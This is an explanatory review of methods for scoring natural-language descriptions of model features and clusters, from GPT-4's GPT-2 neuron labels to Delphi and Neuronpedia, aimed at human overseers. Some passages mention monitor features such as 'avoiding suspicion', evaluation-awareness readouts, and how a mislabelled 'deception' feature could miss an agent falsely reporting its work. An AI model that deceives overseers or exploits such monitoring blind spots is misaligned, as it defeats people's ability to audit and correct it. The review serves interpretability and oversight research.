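# Evaluating natural-language descriptions of AI model features and clusters for human overseers

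## Features, clusters and what a good description must do

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Researchers search the activations for features, which are units that stand for something a person would recognise, such as legal language or misspelt words, and attach a short written description to each. Companies also attach descriptions to clusters, which are large groups of similar inputs or conversations. Another AI usually writes these descriptions. The people who monitor, audit or debug an AI system, its overseers, mostly work from the descriptions because the numbers are unreadable and there are far too many of them. Researchers have several competing ways to test whether a description is true and, separately, whether it helps the person reading it.

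### Neurons, features and clusters

The neuron is the simplest unit with its own activation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that transforms the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) after the model has taken its context into account. A neuron fires when its value is positive. Neurons are poor units of meaning because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call this polysemanticity and attribute it to models storing more concepts than they have neurons, by encoding each concept as a combination of many neurons.

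The most widely used remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, a list of numbers as long as x, which the SAE learns in training and which then stays fixed. Each f is zero or positive and gives the amount of that direction in x for the current input. The b is a constant offset. Training pushes the sum to be close to x and as many f's as possible to be zero. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's f's are above zero for any one input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE for Gemma-2-9b, an openly available language model from Google, that rewrites lists of 3,584 activations using 16,384 directions.

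Each direction, together with its f, is a feature, and the feature fires when its f is above zero. One feature might fire on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Training doesn't guarantee features this tidy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and point out that the objective rewards a close and sparse reconstruction, which is a separate goal from recovering any particular structure behind the activations. Researchers describe and test neurons and SAE directions in the same way, so the word "feature" can cover both.

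A cluster is a group of whole cases: inputs, conversations, or moments in a game that an AI agent is playing. An algorithm represents each case as a list of numbers and groups cases whose lists are similar. A case usually either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, whereas a feature can be active weakly or strongly. Describing a cluster is otherwise the same problem as describing a feature, because in both someone must work out what a set of cases has in common, and there may be nothing.

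### Who reads the descriptions

Some readers are deciding whether a model is fit for release. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a procedure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report its developer published with the model. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scores the readouts of the model's internal state from 1 to 10 on, among other things, whether the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher means the readouts connect this state to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. These results affect how far anyone can trust the model's good behaviour in tests, and they depend on the judge interpreting the readouts correctly.

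Other readers watch a model while it trains. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, lists sample feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An engineer who finds the guilt feature active in a training transcript must decide from its six-word label whether to look further, and perhaps whether to interrupt the run.

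A more routine job is tracking what people do with a model. A company can sort users' conversations into clusters and give its staff a title and a short summary for each cluster. Staff who never open the conversations rely entirely on those titles and summaries.

### How a description comes about

The practice began with image models. In 2017 Bau and colleagues compared the pixels on which a unit fired with pixels that people had already labelled. They scored the overlap by intersection over union, the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together. The method could match units only to concepts on the researchers' list. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used free-text descriptions instead, and in 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron of the older model GPT-2 XL. Others soon applied the same method to SAE features.

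Machines write the descriptions because models have too many features for people to describe by hand. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) puts modern SAEs at between 100,000 and 10 million features per model. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 for a single SAE, and note that studies with manual inspection usually cover about a hundred features. Their three experts needed 45 to 56 seconds on average to judge whether one feature's existing descriptions were adequate. At 50 seconds per feature, judging the descriptions of 262,144 features would take one person about 3,600 hours, or roughly two working years, not counting the time to write them.

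The automated loop has three steps. Software first collects passages on which the feature fires. An AI model, the explainer, then describes what they seem to have in common. Finally, a second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature fires in test passages, and researchers compare its predictions with the real activations. The scorer may judge whole passages (detection) or highlighted words (fuzzing), or estimate the activation word by word (simulation). The test passages should differ from those the explainer saw, because otherwise a description can score well by fitting quirks of that sample.

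Kim and colleagues gave their main explainer 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, because the strongest examples alone may not show what a feature does when it is only weakly active. They collected descriptions from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and also used the Llama model as the scorer.

That overlap points to a weakness in the loop, which is that one AI checks another, or itself, without an answer key. To bring people back in, Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features by how well the descriptions fitted. Each researcher labelled a small number by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, rating between 45% and 51% of features as well explained. That share is rough, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with the answers on a reference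 set of 233 features (F1 of 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect). The researchers' hand labels did much better, at 0.60 to 0.65. However, a member of Kim's team had settled the reference answers with help from an AI, so they are not an independent standard either.

The experts attributed most of the failures to the features themselves, which fired on passages with no common pattern, so no description could have been right. When Kim and colleagues used only thresholds on the automatic scores, without human judgment, they misclassified 58% of these features in the reference set as well explained. An explainer will produce a fluent phrase for a meaningless feature as readily as for a meaningful one, and a scorer may accept it.

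### Five criteria

An accurate description fits the cases that belong to a feature or cluster and excludes those that do not. Measuring this takes two numbers. Precision is the share of cases fitting the description on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of firing cases that the description covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates them with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" scores 1 on both measures. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.67, and "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. A researcher who measures only recall therefore cannot tell "pet" from "animal". Perhaps the most common test has this problem. In it, researchers show people the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits.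 The paper shows that this measures only recall.

A specific description excludes similar cases that do not belong. "Dog" is specific but inaccurate, since it misses the cat. In practice, descriptions are often accurate but not specific. McCann re-examined 722 hand-labelled features from two small models and found that experts had labelled 101 of them "plural nouns". Each label may well have been correct, but 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. A reader who knew only the label would on average still face the equivalent of about seven candidates. The pool mixes two models and many layers, so a reader who also knew a feature's model and layer would have fewer to choose from. Even so, the labels left out differences that the experts had recorded in side notes, such as that one "plural nouns" feature fired in algebra and another in several languages.

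Machine-written labels also tend to be vague or too broad. The filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating descriptions, includes a warning about vague ones such as "things", "terms" and "important words". *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public library of features, tend to be broader than its own and distinguish less well between different features.

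A description's predictiveness is how much a reader can forecast from it alone about new activations, new members of a cluster or new behaviour. A description can fit every example collected so far and still predict new ones badly. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that seemed to fire on all words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", which had its own feature. A reader given the description "words beginning with 'sta'" would have wrongly expected the feature to fire on "state", one of the most common of these words. A reader can also predict well from a description that gives no accurate information about the feature's meaning. If a feature fires on 1% of passages, a reader who knows only that it is "almost never active" can answer "off" every time and be right 99% of the time.

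*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that attributes to an internal state the role it actually plays in producing the output. "Fires on insults" is a claim about a feature's inputs, while "makes the model refuse when a user insults it" is a claim about the model's computation and can be false even if the feature fires on every insult. A faithful description may also be of little use for predicting when a feature fires. For example, "raises the probability of the word 'not'" can describe a feature's effect exactly without indicating which inputs activate it.

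The usual way to check such a claim is to change the feature inside the model and watch the output, but even a successful change can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a toy model, adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). The model has three internal numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the numbers are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The direction that combines the first two numbers in equal parts is active for A and inactive for B, which makes it a good detector. If an experimenter copies A's value along this direction into B, the numbers become (1, 1, 0) and the output rises to 1, the same as for A. But in the unmodified model, the difference in output comes entirely from the third number, since the second is zero on both inputs. The experiment changes the output only because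 it moves information from the first number, which the model ignores, into the second, which affects the output but is normally zero. Steering with this direction would therefore work, but it would be wrong to describe the direction as what normally determines the model's output.

A description is useful if people do a real task better with it than without it. That depends on the reader and the task as much as on the text. A label that is wrong about half the transcripts it picks out may still help an auditor with one day to find sabotage in 5,000 transcripts, provided the other half are worth reading. A perfectly accurate description such as "fires on the word 'the'" will probably not help at all. Correct descriptions can even hinder the reader. One of the three experts in Kim and colleagues' study read the phrase "missing" before looking at the feature's passages, searched them for it,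 found few matches and judged the descriptions inadequate. On closer inspection, the expert found wordings such as "citation omitted" and reversed that verdict, as well as two others like it. The two experts who looked at the passages first showed no such effect, which suggests that the reading order matters, though three people are a small sample.

Recent surveys divide the field along similar lines. Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests into five families:

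- predictive simulation, in which a model uses the description to forecast activations;
- input-based tests of which inputs make the feature fire;
- output-based tests, which change the feature and check the effect on the model's output;
- semantic similarity between the description and a known correct answer;
- human judgement.

Lamsiyah and colleagues classify claims rather than tests, and grade the evidence each claim needs. For a feature description, selected examples of the feature firing are weak evidence on their own. Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples are moderate evidence. Strong evidence requires counterexamples and hard negatives (cases that resemble the positives but don't activate the feature), and a description that distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. Neither scheme covers usefulness to an overseer well. Lamsiyah and colleagues define behavioural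 utility as success at a task such as classification or steering, which a feature can achieve without a description. Feldhus and Kopf include usefulness as judged by humans, but they also observe that interpretability researchers use human evaluation less than researchers in neighbouring fields do.

### A worked example

Which of two descriptions scores better can depend on the measure of accuracy, and the difference between measures is largest for features that rarely fire, as most SAE features do. For example, a hypothetical feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages and has two candidate descriptions. "Legal text" fits 500 passages, and the feature fires on 90 of them. "Indemnity clauses" (promises by one party to cover another's losses) fits 80 passages, and the feature fires on 76 of them.

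| | "Legal text" | "Indemnity clauses" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that fit | 500 | 80 |
| Of these, firing | 90 | 76 |
| Precision | 18% | 95% |
| Recall | 90% | 76% |
| Non-firing passages correctly rejected | 95.9% | 99.96% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-firing passages that the description correctly rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. "Legal text" scores higher on it than "indemnity clauses", even though more than four in five of the passages that fit "legal text" don't make the feature fire. Because there are 100 firing passages and 9,900 others, one missed firing passage lowers the score as much as 99 false matches. "Legal text" makes 406 more false matches than "indemnity clauses", which lowers its score by about 2 points, but it catches 14 more firing passages, which raises its score by 7. F1,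 which combines precision and recall and is low when either is low, ranks "indemnity clauses" higher.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in real networks. They tested whether scores on 18 measures fell when they spoiled a correct description, either by removing a random half of its matching cases or by doubling the number of cases with random additions. Adding cases imitates a description that is too broad. It noticeably lowered F1 for 99.8% of neurons, balanced accuracy for only 54%, and recall for none. Only five measures passed every check, among them F1, intersection over union and ordinary correlation. In their simulations, adding cases lowered every score except recall when a concept covered more than a tenth of the inputs, and the other measures failed only for rarer concepts.

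The choice of test passages can also hide the problem. Suppose a tester draws the 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 random others. The description "legal text" will wrongly match about four of the random ones, so its precision in the test is 96% instead of 18%. The figure is higher only because the test contains almost no legal text on which the feature is off.

Recall matters to an overseer when a feature fires, and precision matters when it stays off. An overseer who takes the feature firing as a sign of legal text will be right 90% of the time, which is the recall. Precision is much lower, because 410 of the 500 legal passages leave the feature off, so its staying off is weak evidence that a passage contains no legal text. When a feature labelled "indemnity clauses" stays off, the evidence that there is no such clause is much stronger, since only 4 of 80 passages with one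 fail to set it off. The difference matters most when the overseer hopes the feature will stay off. If a feature labelled "deception" really fires on characters who lie in fiction, it may stay off while an agent gives a false account of its own work, and an overseer who trusts the label will take this as evidence that the agent is being honest.

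## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

The automated loop goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which OpenAI published in May 2023. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then tested its own descriptions. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the test, known as simulation scoring, is still widely used.

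### The three steps

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the 20 texts with the strongest activations, formatted as a list of tokens and their activations, and wrote a short phrase describing what the texts had in common. Atkinson and Feucht report in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of university course notes, that the team also tried giving GPT-4 random texts, which worked less well.

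In the second step, GPT-4 acts as a simulator. Given the description and a text, but no activations, it predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, from 0 to 10. OpenAI's scoring code, *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, computes each prediction as the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each. For example, probabilities of 10% for 0, 70% for 1 and 20% for 2 give a prediction of 1.1.

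The third step compares the guesses with the neuron's real activations, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's guess, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens. The correlation r is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and around 0 if the two have no linear relation. Doubling every guess, or adding 3 to each, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator can score well without matching the neuron's range of values.

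As a made-up example, suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as "days of the week" and the test text is "We met on Friday at noon".

| | We | met | on | Friday | at | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (average 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess (average 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Real minus average | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Guess minus average | −2 | −2 | −2 | 7 | −2 | 1 |
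| Product | 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 2 | −1 |

The products add up to 33. The squared differences add up to 20 for the real activations and 66 for the guesses, so r = 33/√(20 × 66) ≈ 0.91. The simulator wrongly predicted some activity on "noon" and missed a little activity on "on", but these errors barely lower r because "Friday" alone contributes 28 of the 33.

A real test uses several texts, and the code pools all their tokens before it computes r, so the score of a wrong description can depend heavily on which texts are chosen. Suppose the neuron in the example really fires only on "Friday". If the second text is six tokens about something else, and the neuron stays off and the simulator guesses zero for every token, the pooled correlation is 0.92, an excellent score. If the second text is "See you on Thursday at noon", the neuron still stays off, but the simulator guesses 9 for "Thursday" and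 3 for "noon" as before, and the correlation drops to a mediocre 0.60.

The team also designed a more demanding score, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They divided this by the change from fixing the neuron at its average value, and subtracted the ratio from 1. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means they change the predictions as much as the fixed average does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, the team mostly relied on correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

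### Top-activating and random text

Purely random test texts give the fairest picture of how a neuron behaves in ordinary use, but they test rarely firing neurons poorly. If a neuron fires in one text out of a thousand, ten random texts will almost always miss it, and r is undefined when every real activation is zero. Random texts can also lower the scores of descriptions of polysemantic neurons, because they include weaker and unrelated activations that a phrase based on the neuron's 20 strongest texts may not cover.

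The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, based on five texts on which the neuron fires very strongly and five random ones. These scores were higher because half of the texts show the behaviour GPT-4 had described, and a simulator can raise its score a lot by telling them from the others. OpenAI's 0.8 threshold for a good description refers to this easier test. OpenAI said that such a description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is only part of its behaviour.

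The mixture also makes the test insensitive to descriptions that are too broad. When Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately spoiled correct descriptions, correlation over a full dataset passed both of their checks, but correlation over a top-and-random sample did not. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the order of the texts in OpenAI's files, which GPT-4 never saw, predicts activations better than GPT-4's guesses do.

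### Scores, human descriptions and revisions

Most descriptions did badly even on the easier test. Chen reports an average correlation of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons, and Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. At a correlation of 0.16, the guesses account for less than 3% of the variation in the real activations. Roughly 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.72. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reports that "over 1,000 neurons" scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts about 1,700. By either count, well under 1% of neurons scored that high, and OpenAI remarked that most of those were "not very interesting".

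A low score can come from a bad description, a bad simulator or a neuron that no short phrase fits. OpenAI paid contractors to write their own descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 had missed patterns that people could find and describe. GPT-4 was also a worse simulator than people were, although larger models did better than smaller ones. Contractors who compared descriptions tended to prefer those with higher scores, which suggests that high-scoring descriptions tend to make sense to people as well as helping another AI predict activations.

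Chen repeated the test on the same 400 descriptions with a different simulator, Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses among fixed answers, and the average correlation rose only to 0.197. It fell to 0.017 when the descriptions were shuffled between neurons, so the score, though low, does depend on the content of the descriptions. The small rise with Jev suggests that GPT-4's weakness as a simulator was not the main reason for the low scores, though Jev is only one alternative and did no better than GPT-4 at ranking tokens by activation.

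The neurons themselves were probably a large part of the problem. Scores fell in GPT-2 XL's later layers and fell steeply in larger models. In another experiment, the team searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted it to agree better with the simulator's guesses, and repeated the process. The directions' scores averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain comes from optimising for the score itself, so it doesn't show that the model uses these directions. Still, it fits the case for sparse autoencoders, which also look for directions instead of neurons.

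OpenAI reports that revising the descriptions also raised their scores. The team had noticed early on that the descriptions were too broad, which is unsurprising when the explainer sees only texts on which the neuron fires. They asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its description, such as a sentence about Thursday for the neuron that fires only on "Friday". They then ran these through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 rewrite the description based on the activations. The descriptions may have improved more than the scores did, because narrowing a description that is too broad does little to raise its score on a top-and-random test.

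### Testing the most confident descriptions

Huang and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, examined 300 neurons drawn at random from the 1,700 with the best descriptions, those scoring at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every word or phrase that fits the description and on nothing else. A false positive occurs when a word fits but the neuron doesn't activate, and a false negative when the neuron activates on a word that doesn't fit.

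The researchers built a separate set of test sentences for each kind of error. For false positives, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

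The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons didn't fire on about a third of the words that fitted their descriptions, and half of the words they did fire on didn't fit. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as "color-related words", fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The descriptions were far from arbitrary, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, but Huang and colleagues concluded that it would be risky to rely on them for other work.

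The recall figure is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's 0.8 threshold concerned only strong activations. The precision figure is harder to excuse, because counting weak activations makes high precision easier to reach, and the neurons still did not activate on a third of the words that fit their descriptions.

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a description that scored 0.95 was no more trustworthy than one that scored 0.8. But the sample includes only descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and a relation that holds over the full range of scores can disappear within such a narrow range.

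Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires on "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The neuron doesn't fire on "2001", so the description's precision is 0.5. Simulation scoring catches the error only if "2001" appears in a test text. If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p. For a word found in one text out of a thousand, that is about 0.5%, and the description can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of tests. This calculation leaves out the five top-activating texts, which may well mention 2001 alongside 2000, so the real chance of catching this error is probably higher. The argument holds for errors involving words that don't usually appear together. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by generating test sentences from the description, so that about half of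 them would contain "2001".

They also found that many descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain "related to". For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only toppings. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. The researchers removed ambiguous cases before computing their scores, so the scores understate the uncertainty an overseer would face when reading the same phrases. Huang and colleagues propose writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. This would remove the ambiguity, but readers would need training to understand the explanations.

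### Testing for an effect on the output

A neuron can fire on years without affecting how the model processes them. To test whether a neuron has such an effect, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's value from one input into another. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers rerun the first prompt with the neuron set to its value from the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

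The researchers chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. Because the model spreads such concepts over many neurons, they replaced neurons in groups, from the top 1% to all of them. They ranked the neurons at random, by the simulation score of a description that matched the concept, or by how closely the neuron's real activations followed words for the concept.

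On most tasks, the groups chosen by description had about as much effect as the random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than the groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so neurons with an effect existed, but choosing by description missed them. On most tasks, an engineer who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random.

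The experiment is weaker evidence about any single description, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. Even a perfect description of a single neuron would therefore have failed. In their first test, they also trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activations whether a word fitted a description. With one neuron, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.60 for the described neuron and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, choosing them by their descriptions made little difference, as the classifier reached 0.73 for those with the most similar descriptions and 0.69 for random ones from a single layer.

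### Stated limits and current use

OpenAI had already acknowledged much of this in its announcement. It warned that the descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they "are simply describing a correlation", and that some neurons may represent several concepts at once, or concepts that people have no words for. The team hoped eventually to use such methods to find problems like dishonesty in a model, but thought this was still a long way off.

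Huang and colleagues caution against extending their numbers to newer models, but their reasoning about test texts doesn't depend on the model. A high simulation score means that the description helps another AI predict where the neuron fires in those texts. An overseer who sees only the score can't tell how the neuron responds to similar cases that the test left out, or whether it affects the output.

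Simulation scoring is nevertheless the most widespread type of automated test, according to a November 2025 survey by Feldhus and Kopf, who list ten studies that used it after OpenAI's. They add that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) keeps the correlation but replaces the AI simulator with crowdsourced human raters. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's activations into groups with different meanings, revises each description using feedback from those activations, and reports higher correlations than methods that write the description in one pass.

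Many researchers have switched to simpler tests for SAE features because of cost. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own, using an open model. Neuronpedia now offers both older and newer methods. Its *oai_token-act-pair* method still uses OpenAI's 2023 prompts, but newer models such as GPT-4o write the descriptions. Its *eleuther_fuzz* score uses fuzzing instead of simulation.

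## Scoring feature descriptions at scale with Delphi and Neuronpedia

To avoid the cost of simulation scoring, EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) reason in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so someone who can tell when it is on can predict most of its behaviour. They released their software as open source, and EleutherAI now calls it Delphi. According to Chen, Neuronpedia runs a fork (a separately maintained copy) of Delphi's predecessor, sae-auto-interp. For some features, the site also stores the scorer's answer to every test item, so outsiders can check how a score was produced.

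### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues ran two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE feature fired. In their larger Gemma SAEs, which have 131,000 features each, about 15% of features never fired. For each remaining feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) received 40 passages of 32 tokens with the firing tokens marked, and wrote one short description. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

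A description's score depends partly on which 40 passages the explainer is given. From the passages that most strongly activated one feature, the explainer wrote a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing. Passages from the whole activation range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and a description that covered these scored 0.95. For another feature, the strongest passages worked better. They showed that the feature was about food, often leftovers, and that description scored 0.89. With passages from the full range, the explainer produced a vague phrase about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

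The scorer then answers test questions in batches of five. In detection, it sees the description and a plain passage, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the description. The prompts include worked examples for the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position":

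| Test | Passage (marked tokens in brackets) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Getty Images Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" | Yes |
| Detection | "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings" | No |
| Fuzzing | "Patriots [tight end] Rob Gronkowski had his boss" | Yes |
| Fuzzing | "offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding [men]" | No |

A scorer might well accept the last passage in detection because it is about football positions, but should reject it in fuzzing because the wrong word is marked. Even these examples are not fully consistent, since a passage about a "defensive end" is rejected in detection, while one in which "end" is marked in "Defensive end" is accepted in fuzzing.

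In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages where it doesn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Descriptions of the Gemma features had median scores of 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Descriptions assigned to the wrong features scored 0.51 in both, so the scorer's answers depend on the description. Descriptions of the model's neurons, produced by the same pipeline, scored only 0.62 and 0.59, even after the researchers counted just the 32 most active neurons on each token.

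### Cost and agreement with other measures

Most of the saving comes from shorter prompts. The estimates below assume 100 test passages per feature:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
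| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, and providers of the leading closed models don't reveal these probabilities. Researchers who use such a model would have to pay for the token-by-token version, which costs at least about 30 times as much as fuzzing.

Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing agrees more closely with simulation because both depend mostly on picking out the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well descriptions of 81 features matched particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the two tests that need less compute did about as well as simulation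 or better.

The same description can score high on one test and low on another. One Gemma feature, which fired on the "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", was described as responding to verbs, often formal or descriptive in tone, that "link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 in detection, because nearly all the passages contain such a verb and the description gives little help in choosing between them. Another description, of web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked web address but couldn't predict which part of it would make the feature fire.

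The yes-or-no tests may also miss differences in quality between good descriptions. For a sample of 100 features, human-written descriptions scored about the same as Llama's in fuzzing (0.75 against 0.76) and detection (0.74 for both), but the human-written ones scored higher in simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

### The effect of the settings

A score depends on the explainer, the scorer and the passages as well as on the feature. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2 9B, several of these settings moved the median fuzzing score as much as an eightfold increase in SAE size did:

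| Change | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Scorer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Passages for the explainer: strongest only to full range | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Number of passages for the explainer: 10 to 40 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| SAE size: 16,000 to 131,000 features | 0.73 to 0.76 |

Two teams that test the same SAE with different explainers could therefore report a larger difference in scores than one team would find between two SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. According to Chen's summary of their results, pipeline settings affected scores more than SAE design did, and fuzzing was the least stable measure. The settings also changed which features ranked highest.

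### Random models and random SAEs

If a high score means that a feature reflects something the model has learned, features from a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with copies that had random weights, either those from before training or new ones with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They trained SAEs on all of the models, then had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

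In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did worse in the smallest model, and earlier work found a clear difference in single-layer language models. The overlap is the more worrying result because overseers need descriptions for large models.

The likely reason is that a random model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and its random layers transform that list without erasing the token's identity. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word such as "tasks" or "small", which is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave a token new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

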